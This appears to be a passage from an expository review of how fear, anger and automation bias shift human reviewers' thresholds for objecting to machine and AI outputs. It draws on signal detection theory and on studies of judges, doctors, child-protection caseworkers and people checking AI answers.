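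If the caseworker is angry about something else and trusts the software, the certainty account predicts that they will find the payment, feel sure and stop at page 3. Moons and Mackie's results suggest the same, because trusted software is a shortcut that seems valid. If the caseworker thinks the software is often wrong, the certainty account predicts that they would still stop early, perhaps relying on a stereotype instead, whereas Moons and Mackie's results suggest that they would read on to page 11.

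A caseworker who is anxious about letting fraud through will probably find the £600 quickly and keep returning to it. If they have an hour for the file, they may still reach the letter and the right verdict, though more slowly, but they may not if they have only five minutes. A sad caseworker might read every page, but if the screen first showed a 92 per cent risk of fraud, they could spend some of that effort thinking of reasons the letter might be false.

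The software might also explain its flag in writing. If the explanation accuses the claimant of "brazenly hiding" money, Chen and colleagues' results suggest the caseworker will be less likely to notice that a payment does not prove concealment. The caseworker could still correct the mistake using the letter, whereas the readers in Chen's study had only the argument.

The Austrian survey suggests that it matters little whether the caseworker has had a bad week. If the flag itself makes them angry, they may have noticed that it is wrong or may simply believe that claimants like this one are honest, and the only way to tell which is to check the letter.

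## How fear and anger could shift the point at which a reviewer objects

A reviewer's criterion is the level of suspicion at which she objects. It depends partly on how common she thinks errors are and how much she minds each kind of mistake. Fear and anger could change either.

### Where the best criterion comes from

To keep the expected cost of her mistakes as low as possible, the radiologist should object to an output when:

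probability it is wrong × cost of a miss > probability it is sound × cost of a false alarm

The odds that it is wrong depend on how common errors are and on how this case looks. If p is the share of outputs that are wrong, the odds before she looks are p/(1 − p). She then multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often wrong outputs look this suspicious than sound ones do. Rearranging the inequality shows that she should object when the likelihood ratio exceeds:

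β = [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

With two bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio at a distance x above the midpoint is e^(d′x). It equals β at:

c = ln β / d′

In the earlier example, 5 per cent of outputs are wrong, d′ is 1.5 and a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. β is therefore 19 × 1/19 = 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the best criterion is 0.

People rarely know these quantities exactly. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* treats them as subjective estimates, which may be unconscious. Emotion could therefore change how likely an error seems or how bad a mistake feels. If fear makes the radiologist feel that 10 per cent of outputs are wrong, β becomes 9/19 and c falls to about −0.5. If fear instead makes a miss feel twice as bad, β becomes 0.5 and c falls to about −0.46. Her decisions would look almost the same in both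 cases, but telling her the true error rate would help only in the first.

The real shift would probably be smaller. In a chapter on signal detection theory, the psychologist Michael Landy reports that when one answer is more common or brings a larger reward, people typically move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. He adds that for radiologists and baggage screeners, the rarity of targets favours a high criterion, while the risk of a disastrous miss favours a low one.

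### What a shift would do to 1,000 decisions

The table applies several shifts to the same 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are wrong. The figures are illustrative, not measured effects of emotion. The last column counts each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 19, using unrounded numbers.

| Reviewer | d′ | c | Errors caught | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1.5 | 0 | 39 | 215 | 431 |
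| Needs more suspicion to object | 1.5 | +0.3 | 34 | 140 | 450 |
| Needs less suspicion to object | 1.5 | −0.3 | 43 | 310 | 450 |
| Feels that errors are twice as common | 1.5 | −0.5 | 45 | 381 | 482 |
| Tells wrong from sound less well | 1.2 | 0 | 36 | 261 | 521 |

A shift of 0.3 in either direction raises the total cost by only about 4 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for the fall in d′, but it can greatly change who bears that cost. At c = −0.3, the reviewer catches four more errors but also objects to 95 more outputs that are sound.

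### Anger and imaginary guns

*Emotion Guided Threat Detection* (Baumann and DeSteno, 2010) reports the best-known experiments on how emotion affects this kind of threshold. According to Police1's *Anger sets the stage for seeing threats where none exist*, students spent seven minutes writing about something that had made them angry, something that had made them happy, or their daily routine. They then saw street scenes in which a man appeared for three quarters of a second, holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a wallet, and pressed a key to say which. The man was armed in half of the 40 appearances.

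In one experiment, angry students mistook harmless objects for guns more often than they mistook guns for harmless objects. Students in a neutral state tended to make the second mistake more often, and happy students made both about equally often. A further experiment found no such bias in sad or disgusted students, so the effect was not due simply to feeling bad.

In Baumann and DeSteno's experiments, angry students needed less evidence before they reported a gun (a shift in criterion), but there was no sign that they were worse at telling guns from wallets (a loss of sensitivity). Anger seems to have made guns feel more likely, which would explain at least part of the shift. In one experiment, students had to guess whether a hidden image showed a gun or a wallet, and angry students guessed "gun" more often even though there was only a cluster of dots. Baumann and DeSteno also found that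 changing how often people expected to see guns could remove the bias.

The bias also disappeared when angry students could reconsider each answer without seeing the picture again. Most reviewers have far longer than three quarters of a second, so the bias may mainly affect those who work through long queues quickly.

The closest attempt at replication had mixed results. Wormwood, Neumann and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding emotion in context*, tested students in Boston at three times after the April 2013 marathon bombing. They used a similar task with blurrier pictures and no time limit on the answer. In the first nine days, angry students had a lower criterion and a lower d′ than students in a neutral state. One to two months later, and again after five months, anger had no significant effect on either.

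Wormwood and colleagues had expected the original bias at all three times. They suggest that anger matters more when people already feel surrounded by danger. The angry students were no angrier in the week of the bombing than later, which fits this explanation. But the results for that week come from only 46 students, and both differences were only just significant (p = 0.04). The researchers also excluded ten students who had written about an angry memory but reported no anger afterwards, which may have made the angry group differ from the control group in other ways.

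Wormwood and colleagues also describe a 2008 experiment by Unkelbach, Forgas and Denson, in which people had to decide whether to shoot. Anger made them more ready to shoot at every target, without changing their sensitivity. Across these studies, the lower criterion is the more consistent finding, but it does not appear every time.

### Fear has less consistent effects

The evidence that fear lowers the criterion is weaker. Papini and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of prior and ongoing threat on the false alarm threshold*, asked people to tell faces apart, either by how angry they looked or by identity. An ongoing threat made people more prone to false alarms in both tasks. A threat that had already passed, like the radiologist's lorry, did so only when they were judging identity.

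Two other studies found no such shift. *Acute threat enhances perceptual sensitivity without affecting the decision criterion* tested 52 people on detecting targets, sometimes while they were at risk of an electric shock. The threat raised average d′ from 1.55 to 1.66. The criterion was 0.06 lower under threat when targets were rare and 0.02 lower when they were frequent, but neither the overall difference nor its dependence on frequency was significant. The task could detect a change of criterion, because making targets frequent lowered the criterion by about 0.34. Even if the average shift of 0.04 under threat were real, the reviewer in the table would raise only about 12 more false alarms in 1,000 decisions and catch less than one extra error.

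In *The effect of anxiety and its interplay with social cues*, Silva, Garrido and Soares (2024) tested a judgement closer to a reviewer's by asking 71 people whether two figures made of moving dots were interacting aggressively. The threat of a shock raised reported anxiety from 14 to 38 out of 100 but changed neither d′ nor the criterion. For the criterion, the data were nearly seven times as likely if the threat had no effect as if it had one.

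People did report aggression more readily when a face on the screen reacted to the scene with fear or surprise. They seem to have treated another person's reaction, but not their own anxiety, as information about the scene. Silva and colleagues suggest that the effects of anxiety may fade when people decide slowly. Their participants took about 2.5 seconds, and a reviewer usually takes much longer.

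Fear can also shift judgements of different people in different directions. In *Signal Detection on the Battlefield* (Becker, Mortensen and colleagues, 2011), 249 students imagined being ambushed, wanting revenge for an ambushed friend, or visiting a market. They then identified people as enemies or friends from a letter that flashed over each face. The researchers told them that ethnicity, sex and expression were irrelevant. Students who imagined the market tended to call any angry face an enemy. In the other two groups, this bias disappeared for Western faces but not for Arab ones.

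Imagining an ambush also made students more accurate overall, and imagining revenge made them less accurate. But Becker and colleagues calculated these measures for each face rather than each student, so the results are weaker evidence of how other people would behave. They also manipulated motives without measuring whether the students felt fear or anger.

### Clearances and accusations

People in these experiments looked for threats, whereas a reviewer looks for mistakes. The difference matters because software can either clear someone it should have flagged or flag someone it should have cleared. If anger makes a caseworker readier to see fraud, they will object to more clearances but fewer flags.

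Fear should have the same effect if the caseworker is afraid of letting fraud through, rather than of machine error in general. Fraud gets through if they accept a wrong clearance or object to a sound accusation. Fear therefore makes a miss feel worse when the software has cleared someone, which lowers β, and makes a false alarm feel worse when it has accused someone, which raises β. Expecting more fraud would have the same effect, because clearances would seem more likely to be wrong and accusations more likely to be right.

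Suppose the software makes 25 wrong clearances and 25 wrongful accusations. A calm caseworker with d′ = 1.5 and c = 0 for both catches about 19 of each. If fear makes letting fraud through seem twice as bad, their criterion falls to −0.46 for clearances and rises to +0.46 for accusations.

| | Wrong clearances caught | Wrongful accusations caught | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm caseworker | 19 of 25 | 19 of 25 | 39 of 50 |
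| Caseworker afraid of missing fraud | 22 of 25 | 15 of 25 | 38 of 50 |

(Each total is one higher than the sum of its row because it was calculated from unrounded figures.) Auditors who counted only the total would find little wrong, even though the caseworker now lets about ten wrongful accusations stand instead of six.

Some software is designed to produce more false alarms so that it misses fewer real threats. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments* (2021) describes an algorithm that counts a missed violent crime as eight times as bad as a false prediction of one. Among white offenders in the test data, 85 per cent of its predictions of violence were wrong, compared with 5 per cent of its predictions of no violence. Its designers may have good reasons for that ratio, but a reviewer who feared violence would object least readily to the predictions of violence,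 which were the ones most often wrong.

### What would refute these predictions

The claim that fear makes review one-sided is an inference, since none of these experiments involved checking a machine. To test it directly, researchers could randomly assign reviewers to watch a frightening or neutral film, then have them check a mix of correct and incorrect clearances and accusations, and calculate a separate criterion for each type. If frightened reviewers objected more to both types, the claim would be wrong, and fear would seem to make people suspicious of the machine in general. The claim would also be wrong if neither criterion moved, or if fear only improved d′, as in the experiment with 52 people.

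Researchers would have to establish beforehand which outcome the reviewers feared. Otherwise, almost any one-sided result could count as support for the idea that fear shifts the point at which they object. A caseworker who dreads ruining an innocent family should accept more clearances and reject more accusations, while one who fears clearing a guilty family should do the opposite.

Anger should have different effects depending on whether there is someone to blame. In a fraud case, an angry caseworker should object to more clearances and fewer accusations, much like a caseworker who fears fraud. With a head scan, there is no one to blame, and the appraisal-tendency framework predicts that anger makes such risks seem smaller, so an angry radiologist should accept more clearances and reject more reported bleeds. The prediction about scans is more doubtful because anger-prone people were not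 more optimistic about bad events in Lu and colleagues' replication. The overall prediction would be wrong if anger shifted the criterion in the same direction for fraud and scans, made people reject more accusations of fraud, or had no effect.

One-sided review can also arise without emotion. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) notes that a cautious decision-maker may avoid whichever mistake is more visible to their overseers, as when a lender turns away many people who would have repaid to avoid a few who would default. A caseworker might likewise flag doubtful claims because a missed fraud could end up in the newspapers while a wrongly suspended claim would not. Random assignment to the films would help separate the two explanations, since both groups would face the same consequences for their mistakes.

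Reviewers may also override many clearances because they have information that the software lacks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied child-welfare call workers who decided which reports of possible abuse or neglect needed investigation, using a risk score that was sometimes miscalculated. The workers sent about 30 per cent of the cases with the lowest displayed scores for investigation. They did this much more often when the displayed score was too low than when it was accurate, which suggests that they were not acting only out of fear of missing an abused child. They were also more willing to reject a recommendation to investigate when the displayed score was too high, which such fear would not explain.

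## Evidence from judges, doctors and caseworkers at work

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students or online volunteers judging invented cases. Reviewers are usually trained, and their decisions affect real people. Researchers can't reasonably frighten a judge before a hearing, so they look for upsetting events that happen at unpredictable times and compare decisions made after them with decisions made at other times.

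### Juvenile sentences after a football loss

*Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles* (Eren and Mocan, 2018) examined the sentences that 209 Louisiana judges gave 9,234 first-time young offenders between 1996 and 2012. It matched the sentences to the results of the Louisiana State University (LSU) football team, which has a devoted following across the state. Bookmakers' predictions show roughly what fans expected, so whether the team then won or lost was close to chance. The paper counted a loss as an upset if bookmakers had expected LSU to win by at least four points.

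In the working week after an upset loss, sentences were 32 days longer than after an expected win, an increase of about 6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 6 to 58 days). Neither unexpected wins nor losses in close games had a significant effect, and nor did the games of other prominent college teams. Judges with a bachelor's degree from LSU added 72 days after an upset loss and other judges added 11, as one would expect if the judges who cared most about the team were the most upset. However, the difference between the two groups is only borderline significant, and judges who had attended LSU's law school reacted no more strongly than those from other law schools.

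The result rests on just 14 games and the 781 sentences that followed them. The timing is also odd, because the effect was gone by the second week but was no stronger on Monday than later in the first. David Card and Gordon Dahl found that upset losses in professional football increased domestic violence by about 10 per cent, but only for a short time around the end of the game. A judge's disappointment should also be strongest on Monday, unless colleagues prolong it by talking about the game.

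Nobody measured how the judges felt, so the longer sentences could reflect anger, sadness or something else. Eren and Mocan also cannot rule out that the prosecutors, lawyers and defendants were upset and behaved differently in court.

An upset loss had no detectable effect on whether judges chose custody or probation. That choice is closer to a reviewer's decision to accept or object than setting the length of a sentence is. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a rise in custody from 27 to about 30 per cent, so it does not show that yes-or-no decisions are unaffected by emotion.

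### Heat and hunger

The evidence that weather affects judges has held up much less well. *Temperature and Decisions* (Heyes and Saberian, 2019) analysed 207,000 US asylum cases from 2000 to 2004. For every 10°F (5.6°C) rise in the outdoor temperature, immigration judges made 6.55 per cent fewer decisions in the applicant's favour, even though they worked in air-conditioned buildings. Heyes and Saberian thought the result was consistent with known effects of temperature on mood and willingness to take risks.

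Spamann (2022), in *Comment on "Temperature and Decisions"*, found serious errors in the original study's data. The study used weather readings from Arlington, Texas, for the court in Arlington, Virginia, and calculated daytime averages in Greenwich time. In more than a quarter of the cases, the applicant had withdrawn or abandoned the application before a judge decided it. In the original analysis, a 10°F rise reduced the share of applications granted by 1.1 percentage points. Correcting the errors cut the reduction to 0.4 points, with a margin of error that included zero. When Spamann extended the data to 1990–2019, the estimate became an increase of 0.3 points.

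In their *Correction to "Temperature and Decisions" and Reply to Spamann* (2022), Heyes and Saberian acknowledged errors but maintained that the main result survived. It survived only because they now excluded Chinese applicants, about a quarter of the cases, arguing that a special law had left judges little discretion over most of them. Roodman (2025), in *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)*, found that judges differed from one another just as much over Chinese applicants as over others. He sided with Spamann and concluded that publication bias, or some similar filtering of results, was the only viable explanation for the original finding.

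Studies of temperature and judges' decisions in other courts have had mixed results. Spamann found no effect on sentencing by US federal judges. *The Effect of Outside Temperature on Criminal Court Sentencing Decisions* (Evans and Siminski, 2020) found essentially no effect in 2.8 million criminal cases in New South Wales. Roodman notes that two studies, one in Texas and one in India, did find harsher outcomes on hot days. But the Indian study, *Temperature and convictions* by Craigie et al., could not distinguish an effect on judges from an effect on witnesses, defendants or prosecutors. Heat also affects sleep and concentration, so even a reliable effect might not come from emotion.

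In a better-known study from 2011, Shai Danziger and colleagues reported that parole judges became less likely to rule in a prisoner's favour as a session went on, and more lenient again after a food break. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard questioned whether the order of cases and the timing of breaks were random. If weak applications tend to come just before a break, approvals will fall before it and recover afterwards even if hunger has no effect. The same problem could mislead anyone who audits reviewers. If software puts the most suspicious cases at the top of the queue, a reviewer's decisions will change over the day even if they apply the same standard throughout.

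### Obstetricians after a complication

The health economist Manasvini Singh studied 86,345 deliveries by 231 physicians at two American teaching hospitals. A patient has no control over how her doctor's previous delivery went, so for her its outcome is a matter of chance. According to UMass Amherst, Singh's university, complications in a vaginal delivery made the physician 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more likely to switch to a caesarean for the next patient. Complications in a caesarean made a vaginal delivery 0.6 to 2.4 points more likely. The ranges reflect different ways of analysing the data.

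Li and Colby (2021) report in *Physicians' flawed heuristics in the delivery room* that switching was associated with slightly worse outcomes for mothers and babies, including a higher risk of death. Only the most recent delivery had an effect. The effect was slightly larger when two deliveries were less than 20 hours apart and disappeared when they were more than 72 hours apart.

This pattern is consistent with a feeling that wears off, but Li and Colby consider several other explanations. People remember recent events best, and upsetting events come to mind easily. A physician who has become uneasy about one method may also look harder for signs that the next patient needs the other. Singh (2021) adds that it is hard to call a decision biased when nobody knows how the alternative would have turned out. A doctor who orders more tests after missing a diagnosis might have learned from the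 mistake.

### Caseworkers after a child's death

The largest swings are in child protection. Heath (2023), in *Government Reactions to Tragedy*, searched the archives of 108 American newspapers and found 60 occasions between 1999 and 2019 when coverage of children's deaths from abuse or neglect was unusually heavy. Over the next two years, the rate at which agencies first removed children under ten from their homes rose by 19 per cent relative to places with no recent case of this kind. Heath detected no reaction by agencies to deaths that received less publicity.

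In New York City, removals of children from their homes rose from 1,944 in 2005 to 3,876 in 2006, after the death of seven-year-old Nixzmary Brown filled the front page of the *New York Post* for nine days in January 2006. Within two weeks, the city's child protection agency had disciplined six workers and the mayor had announced 16 million dollars for staff and training. The agency later reviewed all its open cases and changed its policy on investigations. Because so much else changed, caseworkers could have removed more children without being more afraid.

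Most of the extra removals were of children with the highest predicted risk of further maltreatment, and removals did not increase among the four lowest-risk tenths. Hospital admissions for injuries also fell among children on Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, which suggests that some of the extra removals prevented harm. But caseworkers could have removed more high-risk children just by lowering their threshold for removal, without getting better at telling dangerous homes from safe ones. Only about 5 per cent of investigated reports lead to a removal, so the children just below the threshold are still among those at highest risk.

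Removals rose more for Black children than for White children with the same predicted risk, and the gap between their removal rates grew by 31 per cent. In Louisiana, too, sentences after an upset loss rose by 43 days for Black defendants and by 5 days for White defendants, though the statistical evidence for that difference was weaker.

A similar rise followed the case of Baby P, a small boy whose death became national news in England in November 2008. The Independent's *Sharp rise in care applications after death of Baby P* reports that councils' monthly applications to take children into care rose from a low of 367 in June 2008 to 739 in March 2009. Community Care reports that applications had dropped by more than a quarter after new court procedures began in April 2008, and that some councils were also receiving many more referrals. The rise was therefore partly a recovery, but not entirely,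 because 739 is about 40 per cent above the monthly average for spring 2007. But when the family courts agency surveyed the reasons for the increase, respondents mentioned councils' own practices more often than Baby P, according to Full Fact's *Is the case of Baby P still driving a rise in applications*.

### Emotion, memory, learning or blame

Suppose a radiologist misses a bleed on Monday and overrides the software more often for the rest of the week. Fear or a vivid memory could explain this, but she may instead have learned that a certain kind of bright patch is dangerous, or concluded that she would lose her job if she missed a second bleed. We cannot tell from the overrides alone which of these is responsible.

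The details of a reaction sometimes help show whether it came from learning. What a doctor learns from a case should last and apply mainly to similar patients. The obstetricians' reaction disappeared within three days, which is evidence against learning but is consistent with either emotion or memory.

The child protection agencies reacted to publicity rather than to deaths in general, which also makes learning a less likely explanation. One death is weak evidence of how common abuse is, whether or not a newspaper reports it. Publicity makes a case more vivid and the consequences of another mistake worse. Heath's account of how caseworkers decide includes both the guilt they would feel if a child died and the risk of being dismissed. Guilt is an emotion, but a caseworker can calmly act to protect their job. An increase that lasts two years also looks more like a change in incentives or policy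 than a passing fear.

The football study avoids most of these problems, because a lost game does not give a judge information about burglary, remind them of a similar offender or put them at new risk of blame. It is therefore the best of these studies for isolating carryover, although it depends on the fewest events. In a stronger design, professionals would rate their feelings each day, so that researchers could check whether those who were most upset also changed their decisions most.

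### The size of the effects and the role of expertise

The table puts the reported changes on the same scale as the laboratory results. For sentence lengths, the figure is the extra days divided by the overall spread of sentences. For yes-or-no decisions, it is how far the decision threshold would have to move, in standard deviations, to produce the change. The conversions are rough, and the one for child removals assumes that 5 per cent of investigations end in removal.

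| Decision | Reported change | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Juvenile sentence after an upset loss, all judges | 32 days longer | 0.09 |
| The same, judges with an LSU bachelor's degree | 72 days longer | 0.21 |
| Caesarean after a complicated vaginal delivery | Up to 1.1 points more likely | Up to 0.03 |
| Vaginal delivery after a complicated caesarean | Up to 2.4 points more likely | Up to 0.07 |
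| Child removal after a publicised death | 19 per cent more | About 0.09 |

Experiments that induced fear found an average difference of about 0.3, which is probably an overestimate. Most field effects are less than a third of that. One reason may be that the field averages include many professionals who felt little or nothing. For example, many judges presumably don't follow football, whereas nearly everyone in a laboratory group watches the frightening film.

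Small shifts can still do a lot of harm. An extra 32 days on each of the 781 sentences after upset losses adds up to about 68 years, much of it on probation rather than in custody. Because removals are rare, a shift of 0.09 in the threshold for removing a child is enough to separate nearly a fifth more children from their parents.

There is little sign that expertise protects people from these effects. Singh found that more experienced physicians switched methods more often after a complication. The Louisiana judges were trained lawyers with an average age of 56, and they had time to deliberate. But neither study compared experts with novices who had been through the same upsetting event, so expertise might still reduce the effect. Temperature had no detectable effect among judges, but the heat may never have changed their mood, so this result isn't evidence that expertise protects them.

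Differences between professionals can also be much larger than any of these effects. After Spamann adjusted for differences in judges' cases, a judge a quarter of the way from the top of the range still granted asylum over 20 percentage points more often than one a quarter of the way from the bottom.

None of these studies examined people checking an automated recommendation. The Louisiana judges could read a probation officer's report, and the immigration judges and obstetricians reached their own decisions. The federal judges had sentencing guidelines, but these are fixed rules that set a recommended range based on the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's record, not a machine's prediction about a person. Heath calculated the risk scores for the child protection cases afterwards, so no caseworker saw them.

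The child-welfare call workers described earlier did see a risk score, so studying them could fill this gap. Researchers could compare how often the workers overrode high and low scores before and after a publicised death. If fear makes review one-sided, the workers should reject more of the low scores and fewer of the high ones afterwards. Worry about blame could have the same effect, so the researchers would also need to ask the workers how they felt.

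## How often reviewers catch errors made by machines

A reviewer starts from a machine's answer, unlike judges and obstetricians, who mostly reach their own decisions. People miss many machine errors even when nobody has tried to upset them, and the share they miss varies widely. In one large experiment, participants caught 82 per cent of an AI's typing errors but only 31 per cent of the errors that broke the rules of the task. Any effect of emotion would be in addition to this variation.

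### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. If the software wrongly reports a bleed and the radiologist agrees, she makes a commission error, because she follows a wrong recommendation. If it wrongly clears the patient and she moves on to the next scan, she makes an omission error, because she fails to act when the software gives no warning.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a well-known flight simulator study. In 1992 Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave pilots an engine fire to deal with and an automated checklist that wrongly recommended shutting down the healthy engine. Three quarters of the pilots shut it down, although other instruments contradicted the checklist. Only a quarter made that mistake with a traditional checklist.

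Some psychologists think people use the machine's answer to save themselves the effort of looking for evidence, while others think people overestimate the machine. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that both happen. They call it weak automation bias when someone never consults the evidence against the machine, and strong automation bias when someone sees that evidence and follows the machine anyway. More time per scan might help a radiologist who barely looks at the image, but probably not one who notices a bright patch and still defers to the software.

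Complacency usually means monitoring a system too little because it seems to work well. This is close to weak automation bias, and researchers disagree about whether the two are distinct. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, treats them as the same.

Experience does not reliably help people catch a machine's errors. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study in which wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, although the least experienced were the most likely to follow the AI. A 1998 study found that more experienced pilots more often missed problems that the automation had failed to flag (omission errors).

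### Rare errors

Errors may be harder to catch when a system makes few of them. Romeo and Conti report that people check a system less when they consider it reliable. People also tend to miss rare things, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) re-analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only 10 per cent of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1 per cent of those images, even though they knew the proportion in advance.

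Taking a majority vote made this worse. If three people each have the same probability p of spotting a target, and they judge independently, the majority will spot it with probability:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each reviewer has less than a one-half chance of catching an error, a majority vote of three independent reviewers is less likely to catch it than one reviewer alone. When each reviewer's chance is 0.489, as in the experiment, the majority's chance is about 0.484. Epping and colleagues found that majority votes among seven students missed more cancerous cells than the average student did.

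Missing half of the targets is not necessarily a bias, because the best criterion is higher when targets are rare. If 10 per cent of cases are targets, the best criterion for someone with a d′ of 1.5 who considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad is ln 9 / 1.5, or about 1.46, and they would miss 76 per cent of the targets. The students' miss rate is a problem because overlooking cancer is much worse than a false alarm.

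Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies that an AI had handed over as too difficult. When most of the galaxies were of one type, people became less accurate on the common type, not the rare one. They may have expected a more even mix and begun to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers, as students do in multiple-choice exams. By analogy, a reviewer who has approved forty outputs in a row might start to reject sound ones.

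Both experiments involved rare kinds of image, not rare machine errors, so neither directly shows what happens when software is nearly always right. Even if reviewers catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, a more accurate machine can still leave fewer mistakes overall. For example, if the software's error rate fell from 20 to 2 per cent and the reviewer's hit rate fell from 77 to 49 per cent, the share of outputs that are wrong and uncaught would fall from 4.6 to about 1 per cent.

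### Effort, time and the kind of error

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether people object less when objecting takes more work. They showed 2,784 participants ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether each figure was correct. The researchers had in fact chosen the figures, and four of the seven that counted towards the results were wrong.

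Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they objected to a figure. They objected less often than the other half, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer sound figures. They were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for the others. The extra effort seems to have made them need stronger evidence before objecting, without making them worse at telling wrong figures from sound ones. Software that demands written reasons for an override but not for an approval might have the same effect.

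The kind of error made a much bigger difference. Participants caught 82 per cent of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77 per cent of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of errors that had to be recognised by applying the rules for what counts as a valid figure, although those rules appeared on every screen. To catch a mistaken judgement, a reviewer has to be able to make the judgement herself, whereas she can catch a copying mistake by comparing two numbers.

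Beck and colleagues offered some participants a bonus for being in the most accurate tenth, but this made no meaningful difference. It also did not matter whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong.

The evidence on time pressure is less direct. Romeo and Conti list it among the causes of automation bias, along with mental overload and outputs that are hard to verify. In the emissions study, people who took longer missed fewer errors but rejected more correct figures, after adjustment for other differences. Nobody assigned them to work quickly or slowly, so this does not show how a deadline would affect reviewers. Jovchevski and colleagues add that if a reviewer misses errors because of an unreasonable workload, the problem may not be automation bias.

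### Trust in the machine

A week before the emissions task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey on their attitudes to AI. Those who were sceptical of AI were more accurate in the task, and attitudes predicted performance better than demographic factors such as age and sex. But more than half of the figures were wrong, which favours anyone inclined to reject them. The sceptics also rejected more correct figures, so at least part of their advantage may have come from a lower threshold for rejecting figures.

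The table shows how much this could matter by comparing two imaginary reviewers who are equally good at telling wrong outputs from sound ones (d′ = 1.0) but differ in how readily they object.

| Reviewer | Correct decisions if 4 in 7 outputs are wrong | Correct decisions if 1 in 20 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic (c = −0.2) | 70% | 62% |
| Enthusiast (c = +0.2) | 68% | 75% |

An employer who hired sceptics on the strength of the emissions study might therefore get more mistakes if the software was usually right.

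An experiment with teachers gives better evidence that people treat a machine's error differently from a colleague's. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each of 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10, and asked what mark it deserved. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out. For some teachers the fair mark was 8, so the 5 was too harsh, and for others it was 2, so the 5 was too lenient.

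A teacher who left the mark at 5 would be 3 points away from the fair one. When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up 1.39 points away on average if a colleague had supposedly given it and 1.59 points away, about 14 per cent further, if an AI supposedly had. Goulas and colleagues report a difference of 22 per cent after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics. When the mark was too lenient, it made no significant difference who had supposedly given it.

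Teachers corrected only part of the error whichever label they saw. On average they removed about half of a harsh error and less than half of a lenient one. Some may have been swayed by the 5, while others may have chosen to be generous, since several commented that marks should reflect a student's circumstances.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let the AI's harsh marks stand because it seemed competent. But the teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague, which does not fit this explanation well. They also gave those ratings after choosing a mark, so the ratings could partly be a justification for it. The evidence that the label had an effect is stronger than the evidence for this explanation of it. If caseworkers react the same way, they will be more likely to let an unfounded accusation of fraud stand when it comes from software than when it comes from a colleague.

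### Discriminatory recommendations

A reviewer may also have to stop outputs that are accurate on average but unfair. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested this with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose whom to hire or lend to in twelve pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

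Some professionals chose alone. Others had help from a fair AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a discriminatory AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, but followed neither very often. Even when an AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if they had chosen at random. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, so Gaudeul and colleagues see this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

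The discriminatory AI still influenced whom the professionals chose. Those who chose alone tended to favour women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the discriminatory AI favoured men. The discriminatory AI also made them less likely to choose Italians. Reviewers can therefore distrust a machine and still pass on its bias, because even a weak influence adds up when it always pushes in the same direction.

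Reviewers may have reasons to accept an output they know is unfair, so the professionals did not necessarily miss the discrimination. The discriminatory AI predicted the applicants' performance better than the fair one (about 91 per cent accuracy in the hiring task, against 85), and the professionals' pay depended on that performance. In follow-up interviews, participants also put their company's interests above their own view of fairness.

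### When advice becomes misleading

In most of these experiments, the reviewer saw the machine's answer straight away. If people answer first and then see the advice, researchers can count how many correct answers they abandon after seeing it. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) re-analysed five earlier experiments, two of which used this design. In one, 244 non-experts judged works of art, and in the other, 223 professionals with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology judged skin conditions. Each person made 24 judgements, and the AI was wrong in five of them.

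| | Art | Dermatology |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before seeing wrong advice | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Correct after seeing wrong advice | 34.0% | 43.9% |
| Kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong | 67% | 85% |
| Corrected a wrong answer when the AI was right | 31% | 10% |

The professionals lost less accuracy, but they also ignored most of the advice that would have helped them. They may have been less willing to follow the AI in general, rather than better at recognising its mistakes. Similarly, people in the art experiment who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −0.42).

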